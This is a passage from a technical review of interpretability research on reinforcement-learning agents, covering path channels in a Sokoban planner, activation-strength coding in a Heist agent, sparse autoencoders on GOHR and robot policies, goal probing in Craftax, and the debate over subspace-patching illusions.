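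This rule is explicit, unlike the selection of the maze network's eleven channels. But the threshold is less strict than it sounds, because most squares have no future push. Suppose 200 of 10,000 squares have a future push to the right, and a channel is highly active on 90% of those and 10% of the others. Its AUC could be around 0.96, yet it would be highly active on 180 squares with such a push and 980 without one.

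The automatic labels had an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand labels. For example, two methods would get this score if each chose 38 channels and they had 28 in common. The program is good enough for a first pass, but its labels differ from the hand labels on many channels.

That disagreement probably explains why the paper's tables give different counts for the main network:

| Table in the paper | Box channels | Agent channels |
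|---|---|---|
| Summary of the hand labels | 20 | 10 |
| Full list of the hand labels | 20 | 18 |
| Comparison of five networks | 31 | 7 |

The first two rows can be reconciled, because the full list counts the eight next-action channels as agent channels and the summary lists them separately. The third row differs in substance, because at least eleven of its 31 box channels do not appear as box channels in the hand labels.

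Some of them may come from the combined group. The team's notes describe two channels in that group as responding only to boxes moving left, so a program could reasonably label them box channels. Others may be agent channels. When the agent pushes a box, both move in the same direction from neighbouring squares, and channels are often displaced by a square, so it can be hard to tell whether a channel follows the agent or the box. Whatever the cause, the count of 20 box-path channels depends on the labelling method as well as on the network.

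The program makes it practical to examine other networks. FAR AI, the organisation behind the research, has released five DRC(3,3) networks, and the paper applies the automatic labels to the main one and to the other four, which began training from different random weights. The other four also have path channels, so these channels are not an accident of one training run. The channel numbers differ from run to run. The detailed reading of the kernels comes from the main network, and finding the same kinds of channel in the others does not show that the kernels between them work in the same way.

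In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a talk on the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest using the network as a test case for automating interpretability. Du and Chung (2026) have since tried something similar in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 75.8% of eleven findings. They were good at choosing quantities to probe but worse at designing interventions, and they missed that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

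### What remains unexplained

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The account does not explain when it switches. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square or changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes change which plan it chooses. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

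Some of the answers may lie in the 21 unlabelled channels. The paper calls them "not very useful" in its list of labels, but says in the main text that their activations are sometimes important and that the network appears to use them on harder levels. The researchers suspect that these channels help determine which paths the network favours.

The account also covers only one game and one architecture, a ConvLSTM, which is unusually well suited to the game. Its channels are shaped like the board and its kernels are small, so it can easily learn to spread a path from square to square. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or a recurrent network without convolutions might learn a different algorithm.

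Evidence from other designs so far comes mainly from probes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes for the agent's moves to recurrent Sokoban networks of different depths. The plan decoded from a four-layer network was at first more complete than the one from a two-layer network, but the shallower network caught up over the next few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. So plans that improve over time also appear in other recurrent networks. Only by studying the weights of those networks can we determine whether they also have path channels and extension kernels.

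## Quantities spread over shared channels

The path channels in the Sokoban agent and the cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found in the maze agent can be labeled because each has roughly one function. But a network can also track several objects with the same channels, which respond to each object with a different strength. If a channel's activation averages 1 when the target is a blue key, 2 for a green key and 3 for a red key, it indicates which key is the target, but a search for a channel specific to the red key would find nothing.

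This is coding by activation strength. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, reported evidence of it in a 2026 thesis on an agent that plays the key-collecting game Heist.

### One walk with four different objects

In Heist, the agent walks through a maze to a gem. Up to three locked doors block the way, and the agent opens them with the blue, green and red keys, in that order. The network has five convolutional layers, like the one in *Understanding RL Vision*. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because a network this small didn't learn a successful policy from a fixed set. By the end, its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

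The Cape Town researchers recorded a single walk through a T-shaped maze and made four versions of the picture at every step, changing only the object at the end of the arm, which was one of the three keys or the gem. They ran all four versions through the network and averaged each channel over its squares.

In the channels that differed most between objects, this gave four roughly parallel curves, one above another. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers. The researchers conclude that the objects share channels and that activation strength encodes which object is the target.

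The correlations are weaker evidence for sharing than they look, because correlation ignores a constant difference between two curves. Suppose a channel averages 1, 2, 3 and 2 over four steps for the other objects, and a blue key always adds 5. The blue-key curve is then 6, 7, 8 and 7, and its correlation with the other curves is exactly 1, even though the channel distinguishes only blue keys. The spacing of the curves is better evidence, since all four objects gave different levels in the plotted channels. Counting the channels that separate all four objects, and those that separate only one from the rest, would measure sharing directly.

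The swap also can't separate the object in the picture from the object the agent is heading for, because the maze contains only one object. The swapped objects differ in colour, so an untrained copy of the network might produce parallel curves too.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If strength encodes the target, then adding a constant to every activation in a layer might change the target. The researchers tried this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Each object's position within its arm varied between trials. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but without intervention it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. These were the most notable results:

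| Layer | Number added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem, 50% |

The number +4.8 contains no information about where the green key is, so the route must have come from the network itself. But if the key was always in the same arm, the offset might have steered the agent toward that arm rather than toward the key, a possibility that shuffling the objects among the arms would rule out. The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing when the offset was extreme. Other kinds of steering, including vectors like the cheese vector, gave the researchers much less control over this agent.

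It was hard to predict which offset would lead to which object, partly because adding c to every activation changes any weighted sum of them by c times the sum of the weights. Some units in the next layer therefore go up and others go down, by amounts that depend on weights nobody has examined. A useful control would be to add 4.8 to a random half of the channels and subtract it from the rest. If the agent still went to the green key, the overall level of activation would be a poor explanation of its choice.

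### Negative values and places still to visit

To find out why the overall level might matter, the researchers tracked the channel averages through complete games. The averages of the most variable channels jumped whenever the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, values were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object rose to nearly zero. Over one game, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

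The researchers call this spatial gating and use it to explain the offsets. Raising every activation makes the layer look as it does later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. By the same reasoning, an even larger increase should send the agent to the red key and then the gem. In conv4a, however, the agent went to the red key when the researchers lowered the activations. They suggest "some kind of wraparound effect" may be responsible, but are unsure.

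A step that squares the activations, as some forms of pooling do, could cause such an effect. Squaring −12.6 and +12.6 gives the same result, so lowering a value near zero would have an effect similar to raising it. Researchers could test this by flipping the sign of every activation in the layer, which should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged if the next step squares them.

The researchers tested gating more directly by clamping activations at zero (holding them fixed at that value) in three arms of the cross maze. The maze itself stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every trial. It avoided the clamped arms whichever objects they contained, so the effect depends on place rather than on the object.

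The researchers then looked for a smaller set of channels that would do the same. They used backward elimination, which starts with all 32 channels and removes them one by one as long as the effect remains. Thirteen channels were enough to keep the agent out of clamped regions every time, and removing a single channel from this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Removing channels in a different order might have led to a different set, so the other 19 may carry some of the same information.

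The paper describes the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing objects the agent should collect later. The clamping result favours the first description. If negative values suppressed an object, setting them to zero should have made the object more attractive, but the agent stayed away from it.

Clamping to zero is also better evidence than another experiment, in which the researchers set one channel to various values at a single location. Different values of that channel could send the agent to different objects, as one would expect from coding by strength. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may reveal little about how the network normally chooses a target. Zero is within the normal range and close to what the network produces around an object the agent has already collected.

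Clamping a region removes positive activations as well as negative ones, along with anything else the channels carry about that part of the maze, so the agent may have avoided the region because the layer no longer showed an open path there. Setting the negative values and the positive values to zero in separate tests would show which of them the agent depends on. The result also concerns places, so it doesn't confirm that strength identifies objects. That claim still depends on the object swaps, the offsets and the extreme edits.

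The researchers suggest that an agent with several goals may represent them differently from an agent with one. Alternatively, the Heist network may share channels because it has fewer of them, since conv4a has 32 and the layer that Mini and colleagues studied has 128. Training the small network on the cheese maze would help separate these explanations. Most of the Heist results come from one saved version of one network. The gating pattern appeared in versions saved at other points in training, but the details of individual channels changed.

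### A layer that scores worse than its own channels

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict which object the agent had to collect next and which direction it should move:

| Accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction to move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

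They interpret this as the convolutional layers identifying the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turning it into a direction. The decline in target accuracy after conv3a fits this account, but direction accuracy is only 3.7 points higher at fc2 than at conv3a. The next target can also be determined from the picture, because it is the first object in the fixed order still on the board, so these scores need the usual comparison with an untrained network.

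The conv1a layer as a whole scores 20%, which is worse than guessing among four equally common objects. But the researchers found single channels in it with accuracies above 90%: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. Their explanation is that the first layer detects objects in separate channels, and the second combines these signals into a form that a linear probe can read.

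This explanation can't be right if both tests use the same activations to predict the same quantity. A linear probe on the whole layer can give zero weight to every channel but one, so the best whole-layer probe must do at least as well on its training data as the best single-channel probe.

The two tests probably measure different things. The whole-layer probe has to choose among all the objects, but a single-channel probe may only have to decide whether the target is the blue key. If the four objects are equally common, always answering "no" is right 75% of the time, so 90% is only 15 points above that baseline. Even a perfect blue-key detector would be right only 50% of the time when choosing among all four objects, because it would have to guess among the other three whenever the target wasn't the blue key.

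The single-channel scores could also mean very little. If "90% on blue keys" is the share of blue-key cases that a probe labels "blue", a probe that always predicts "blue" would score 100%. Reporting how often each probe predicts "blue" when the target is something else would show whether this explains the scores.

A difference between the questions still wouldn't explain a score as low as 20%, because a probe that combined several good detectors should do far better. The whole-layer probe may have failed to train. The first layer has the largest grids, so a probe that reads every square has many weights to fit and can easily overfit. The fc3 result also suggests a problem with the probes. This layer produces the action probabilities of an agent that plays almost perfectly, so the next move's direction should be easy to decode, but the probe scored only 21.1%. Until someone scores the whole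 layer and its single channels on the same question, the 20% is poor evidence that the layer lacks a readable target.

### Looking for better units with sparse autoencoders

The objects might still have separate units if each unit is a combination of channels. Networks can represent more quantities than they have channels by giving each quantity its own direction in activation space. This is called superposition, and it makes a single channel respond to several unrelated quantities. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions without labels by rewriting each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

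Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use the standard form. For a list of activations x, an encoder computes the strength αᵢ of each feature i, and a decoder adds up the features' directions uᵢ:

αᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = d + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, eᵢ is a list of encoder weights, and bᵢ and d are constants. Each uᵢ has length 1. Training minimises the loss

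L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the loss is lower if the autoencoder can reconstruct x with only a few of them.

Suppose a layer has two channels and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal the first feature at strength 1.2 plus the second at 1.6, for a total strength of 2.8. They also equal the third feature alone at strength 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty favours the third feature because the total strength is lower. If one quantity usually makes the two channels rise together in this ratio, the third feature will track it better than either channel.

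For Heist, the researchers trained five autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a. Each reads the activations at one square at a time and has four times as many features as the layer has channels. When they replaced the activations with the reconstructions, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. But they found no features specific to particular objects. The features changed in strength between stages of the game, much as the channels had. Clamping a single feature to different values could also send the agent to different objects, although most of these values were again far outside the normal range.

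The researchers take this as confirmation that the channels are not just mixtures of separate object features. However, an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly without finding any structure in it. This layer has 32 channels, and the autoencoder has 128 features. If λ is too small, the autoencoder can use one feature for the positive part of each channel and another for the negative part. This takes only 64 features and reconstructs every activation exactly, but it just copies the channels. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that only a few features are active at each square.

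This kind of autoencoder would also have difficulty separating objects that are coded by strength. If blue, green and red keys produce strengths of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a feature can respond to red alone by switching on above 2.5. But no feature can respond to green alone, because a feature that increases between 1 and 2 will keep increasing up to 3. The lack of object-specific features is therefore consistent with coding by strength, but also with an autoencoder that copied its input.

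Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had addressed the same problem with matrix factorization in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their method looks for fewer directions than there are channels, and some of the 16 directions they display still had mixed labels, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Sparse autoencoders have many more features, but DuPlessie (2026) notes in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* that they have been little studied outside language models. DuPlessie trained them on a network that had learned a simple task with DQN and found several interpretable features. The number of dead features, which never become active, helped to predict how well the network itself performed.

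### An agent that has to guess the rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a task with a quantity that the agent can't see. In the Game of Hidden Rules, or GOHR, the agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each into one of four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule, which was one of these two in every episode:

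| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree about every shape, so the result of the first move shows which one applies. The agent is a small transformer that receives the current board and up to eight previous rounds. It learned first by imitating successful moves and then by reinforcement learning. In the rollouts that Tan and colleagues show, it starts with a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects it. Its weights don't change during these rollouts, so it must work out the rule from the previous rounds.

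The autoencoder read the activations from which the agent chooses an object and a bucket. Tan and colleagues added a third term to its loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σᵢ zᵢ + 0.1 ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of feature strengths, ℓ is the agent's scores for its possible actions, and G is a linear function that predicts those scores from the features. The added term favors features that preserve information about the agent's action.

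Tan and colleagues checked the features against eight quantities, the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose. For each quantity, they selected every feature whose precision exceeded a threshold, then measured recall as the share of true cases in which at least one selected feature was active. They used 10,000 held-out samples. At a threshold of 80%, recall averaged 78.5% for shapes and 100% for buckets.

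The perfect score for buckets is less informative than it looks because the bucket is part of the agent's own action, which the third term of the loss encourages the features to preserve. Combining features also inflates recall and, here, lowers precision. Each selected bucket feature had a precision of at least 80%, but when any selected feature for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time. This can happen when features are active on the same true cases but different false ones. For example, if four features are all active on the same eight true cases, and each is also active on two false cases of its own, each has a precision of 80%, but the group's precision is 8/16, or 50%.

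Neither group of quantities includes the rule itself, the most interesting quantity because the agent has to infer it. Some individual features are more closely related to the rule. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is trying rule 2 before it knows which rule applies. Another is active on successful moves of squares to bucket 2, which are correct only under rule 1. Tan and colleagues describe each feature from the 64 decisions that activated it most strongly, so weaker activations might not fit the description.

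A feature that tracked the inferred rule should respond to rule 1 whatever the shape, and it should change after a rejection even if the agent's next action uses the same bucket. For example, the agent might wrongly put a triangle in bucket 2 and then correctly put a square there. Comparing those two decisions would keep the bucket the same while the agent's guess about the rule changed. Tan and colleagues did not edit any features, so their results also don't show whether the agent uses them.

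### Names that have to hold on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues used stricter rules for labelling features in three robot policies, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. These networks learned largely from demonstrations rather than reward. Before looking at any activations, they listed the quantities they would accept as labels. The list included states, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". In the simulated tasks, the simulator supplied the true values.

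A feature received a name only if it was active above a set level at least 50 times, the quantity was true in at least 90% of those cases, and the feature was active in at least 5% of all cases where the quantity was true. The name then had to pass the same test on held-out episodes. The cases had to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode. GOHR's scoring formula has no minimum count, so a feature that was active only once could have a precision of 100%.

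In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 decision features and between 13 and 28 state features kept their names when tasks began from new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rules to individual neurons, raw activations, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the network, and none produced a name that held. This autoencoder was not just copying its input, since about 50 of its 16,384 features were active at a time and, on one set of tasks, its reconstruction left about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

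In π0.5, the autoencoder's features covered 42 to 53 quantities per simulated task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activations and 8 to 11 for random directions. Some quantities are evidently so easy to match that even random directions pass the test, so passing it means little for those quantities.

The rules also allow a feature to be named after a quantity it tracks only part of the time. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 cases, and a feature is active in 50 of them and in 5 other cases, the feature has a precision of 91% and a recall of 5%. It qualifies for the name "gripper closing next" even though it misses 950 cases. Several such features might cover the quantity together, but readers can overestimate how many cases a single feature detects if they rely on its name.

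Ahmed and colleagues also dispute a finding by Swann and colleagues that most autoencoder features in robot policies are specific to a few episodes or scenes. On OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues counted fewer than one in 200 features as general. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the share was this low because the earlier team averaged each frame's activations into one vector and named features by inspection. But at most 59 of Ahmed and colleagues' own 16,384 features, or about one in 280, kept a name on any set of OpenVLA tasks. Other features might be general without matching a quantity on the list, so the two results are compatible, and neither shows what share of features is general.

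To check whether OpenVLA uses its decision features, the researchers clamped each one in turn to 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot moved. For twelve of fourteen movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or adding random directions of the same size raised it by no more than eight percentage points. This shows that the features can drive the arm in specific directions, but the clamped values were outside the normal range, as in the extreme Heist edits. Setting a feature to zero when it is normally active would be better evidence that the policy ordinarily relies on it.

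The same test gave the opposite result in π0.5. Clamping a feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. The feature had predicted these movements accurately on held-out episodes. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder was not the cause.

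## Where decoding and intervention disagree

The edits to π0.5 at least changed how the robot moved. More often, a probe predicts a quantity well, but editing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The agent may not use the quantity, or the edit may not have changed the representation it uses. Edits also sometimes change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works.

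### Probing for goals in Craftax

Craftax is a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player earns rewards for achievements and has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools along the way. Many achievements have prerequisites. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. *Searching for Goals* hypothesised that an agent playing such a game might keep track of its current subgoal in an internal variable, and that overwriting this variable might redirect the agent without retraining.

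The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that read a buffer of past observations, given as symbols rather than pictures. After the agent had trained for a billion steps, linear probes were fitted to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. The researchers conclude that the activations contain no additional information about these goals and that the agent doesn't appear to represent goals explicitly. The results support only the first conclusion, and only for information that a linear probe can read. A quantity that is easy to read from the input can still be present in the activations and used by the agent,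 as the position of the cheese is in the maze network. A more informative comparison would score both probes only where the observation doesn't determine the goal, for example when coal and iron are equally close and the agent could use either.

The researchers also used the probes' weights as steering vectors, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

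They had more success with the agent's weights. They trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and penalised changes to the weights. They then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new reward.

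This method redirects the agent, but it doesn't locate a variable the agent was already using. The new behaviour came from training on the new reward, and the penalty favours small changes, so it isn't surprising that changing a few weights produced most of the effect. A useful control would reward something pointless in the ordinary game, such as walking in circles. If that took just as few weights, the small number would not be evidence of goals the agent already had.

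Training the agent to hunt zombies and training it to hunt skeletons changed many of the same weights, as expected for tasks that need similar skills. Five training runs with the same reward also changed many of the same weights, whereas five random sets of that size would have almost none in common. But some weights may change a lot whatever the reward, so the overlap between runs with different rewards is a better baseline than chance. When the researchers copied the changed weights for two rewards into one agent, it usually pursued both goals. They think the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which training can strengthen, rather than a planning process whose goal someone could replace.

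An earlier project tried to make goals easier to find by alternating between two of them in training. Its agent moved around a 4×4 grid with a blue key, a purple key, a third key of another colour and a moving obstacle. At first, the blue key earned nearly 1 point and the others 0.1. Every 15 rounds of training, the blue and purple keys swapped values. The agent learned to switch quickly, usually averaging between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of each phase, although it couldn't learn either task from scratch in 15 rounds. The researcher suspected that the network had a separate, replaceable representation of the goal and hoped to edit it so that the agent would fetch a key of a new colour. The published update covers only the training and doesn't establish whether such a representation exists.

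The observations look the same whichever key is valuable, so this agent must store the current goal in its weights. The goal never varies within one saved version of the agent, so a probe on that version could not have found it. Copying the most-changed weights from a blue-key version into a purple-key version, as in Craftax, would be a better way to look for it.

### Above chance, but below a simpler rule

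A result can also look like confirmation because the comparison is too easy. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, trained agents on recorded journeys to reach any given goal in a maze. One version of the policy received the distances from 256 landmarks to the goal and processed them with attention, which gives each landmark a share of a fixed total. Such a network could find the length of the shortest route by computing

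d(s, g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + d(aᵢ, g)]

where s is the agent's position, g is the goal and aᵢ is a landmark. For each landmark, the formula adds the distance to the agent and the distance to the goal, and the smallest sum belongs to a landmark on or near the best route. If the policy worked this way, most of its attention should go to that landmark.

Over 4,096 pairs of positions and goals, the landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 times its chance share of attention in one training run and 1.85 times in another, compared with 1.59 and 1.43 times for the landmark with the smallest sum. The landmark nearest the goal can be identified without knowing where the agent is, so the attention to the landmark with the smallest sum is weaker support than it might seem.

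The two rules often favour the same part of the maze. In a straight corridor with the agent at square 0 and the goal at square 10, a landmark at square 9 is close to the goal, and its distances to the agent and the goal also have the smallest possible sum, 9 + 1 = 10. A policy that attended only to the goal's surroundings would therefore give shortest-path landmarks a larger share of its attention than expected by chance.

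The size of the effect also counts against route-finding. With 256 landmarks, 1.59 times chance is only about 0.6% of the total attention. Several landmarks can tie for the smallest sum, but if ten shared all the attention equally, each would still receive about 26 times chance. The route through the landmark with the most attention averaged 9.0 cells in one run and 11.8 in the other, versus 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the policy attends to the area around the goal. That fits better, although 2.52 times chance is still only 1% of the attention.

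A trained probe would not have helped here. Sakib and colleagues found that probes predicted distances almost perfectly from a learned representation of the goal, from a random transformation of it, and from the goal's bare coordinates. In a fixed maze, the goal's position determines all its distances, so any representation that identifies the goal also has the information needed to predict them.

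In agents without attention, replacing the exact distances with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze, made no clear difference. In one large maze, agents given random numbers succeeded 31.9% of the time, and agents given exact distances succeeded 30.0% of the time. The researchers trained new agents for each kind of input, so the result shows only that an agent can learn to do without the distances. An agent trained with them might still use them, and scrambling the distances after training would test that.

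### Units the agent needs

Removing a unit and watching the agent fail doesn't reveal what the unit encodes, even though it seems like stronger evidence than decoding. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari games with their convolutional filters frozen at random starting values. Only the later layers learned, beginning with a fully connected layer of 64 units. In three comparable runs on Pong, only 5, 7 and 11 of those units were active (average activation above 0.01). Normally trained networks used nearly all 64.

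Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The three agents scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, and setting their active units to zero reduced all three scores to −21. Keeping the active units and zeroing the others barely changed the scores.

This result is close to what the definition of "active" guarantees. The other units are almost silent, so removing the active ones leaves the next layer with hardly any information about the screen. The agents with normally trained filters also fell to −21, but removing their 64 active units removes the entire layer. These results show that the policy depends on information about the screen and that this information passes through these units. They don't show whether a given unit tracks the ball, the paddle or something else.

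Norton also removed the active units at 5 million training steps, long before the agents played well. The agents then scored −21, which Norton takes as evidence that the small set of units was already essential. But two of the three agents also scored −21 with all their units intact, so removing units could not have lowered their scores.

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, active units were not always necessary. Always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best score, so an agent can do fairly well without using the screen. Removing both of one agent's active units lowered its score only from 22.7 to 21.1.

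One Pong agent played at expert level with three active units. Norton calculated a Fisher ratio for each, which compares how much a unit's average value differs between actions with how much its value varies within each action. Two of the units had ratios of 0.72 and 0.80, but the ratio for unit 54 was only 0.014, so its value is almost no help in predicting the agent's move. But removing unit 54 cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4.

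Norton argues that unit 54 mainly serves the critic, because it has a correlation of 0.52 with the estimated return. But another of the three units has a correlation of 0.51. The critic also plays no part in choosing moves after training, so removing a unit that served only the critic would leave the score unchanged. Removing unit 54 does change the score, so the policy must use it too.

A unit with a low Fisher ratio can still be necessary for the agent's play. Suppose one unit tracks the height of the ball and another tracks the height of the paddle. If the paddle stays close to the ball, the agent moves up and down about equally often at every height, so neither unit predicts the move by itself. The difference between the two units does predict the move, and removing either one would ruin the agent's play.

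Unit 54 might also track nothing. As with the maze channels, zero may be an unusual value for it. Replacing its value with its average would avoid this problem, but would still hurt performance if the policy needed the height of the ball.

### Patching a direction can open an unused pathway

The maze experiments replaced the activations of whole channels. Researchers can also replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, which is useful if a quantity is spread over many units. If h is the list of activations, h′ is the list from another input and v is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

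h(patched) = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can work through two units that normally contribute nothing to the output. Their toy network copies its input to its output through unit 3, which has an output weight of 1. Unit 1 also follows the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is 0 for every input.

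| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row uses a direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the two units. Unit 2 then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output, which becomes 5, just as if the input had changed. Unit 3 still has its old value. The patch works because v combines unit 1, which differs between the inputs, with unit 2, which affects the output.

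Copying both units completely would set them to 5 and 0 and leave the output at 1. So the eleven cheese channels can't produce this effect among themselves when researchers replace them completely. Mixing them with the other 117 channels could still activate a normally idle pathway, which may explain part of the 11% of actions that changed when the cheese was in the same place.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. To find where the model represents the order of the two names, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose replacement best changes the output. They searched both a fully connected layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and the residual stream, the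 running total to which each layer adds its output.

Each patch's effect was measured by how much it reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they replaced | Fully connected layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
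| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the middle row uses the part of the direction that three important attention heads can read, as an approximation. The direction there passes both checks. In the fully connected layer, removing the part of the direction that can't reach the output eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole layer slightly favours the right name. An effective direction existed even after that layer was given random weights, so its existence is poor evidence of what the layer has learned.

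#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that one can also read the toy network as computing x − x + x. In terms of its units,

output = (unit 1 + unit 2) − (unit 1 − unit 2) + unit 3

After the patch, the first bracket is 5, while the second bracket and unit 3 are still 1, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this reading, the network contains three copies of the input, two of which normally cancel, and the patch changed one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They think cancellation is an unlikely explanation for GPT-2, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers.

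Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table's middle row is faulty because even unit 3 fails it, but unit 3 passes when its direction is scaled correctly. A patch requires a direction of length 1. They use the part of unit 3's direction that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than that, and calculate that patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. They say that rescaling the direction would make the failure worse, but in this example the rescaled patch moves the output all the way to 5.

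The direction along units 1 and 2 then also passes the check, because its connected part points the same way. If a network's only output is a weighted sum, only one direction affects that output, and copying the activations along that direction always copies the output. The check is useless in the toy network for this reason, not because it rejects unit 3. It is more meaningful in GPT-2, because the layer has 768 outputs.

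Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the direction in the fully connected layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so they would say that the search found nothing in that layer. The percentage reduction in the gap between the two names can also look large when little has changed. If the names have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, and a patch moves them to 0.5025 and 0.4975, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without reversing the answer.

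For a trained agent, whether the pathway is active in ordinary play matters more than whether to call this an illusion. Researchers could check by measuring activity along the part of the direction that can affect later layers while the agent plays normally. If that activity hardly varied with the position of the cheese, the agent would not be using it to find the cheese, even if a patch could send the mouse somewhere else.

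### Why an edit can fail

The Craftax steering vectors may have failed because the agent has no explicit goals, as the researchers suggest. But an edit can fail even when the agent uses the quantity.

The probe may be reading a copy of the quantity that doesn't affect the agent's output. Suppose units A and B both equal x, but only B affects the output. A probe that reads only A will predict x perfectly, but editing along its weights won't change the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, tend to give more weight to directions that don't affect the output. In the example, a penalised probe would give A and B roughly equal weight, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. Editing along that probe's weights would change both copies. The lower edit scores of the Sokoban probes may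 have a similar cause.

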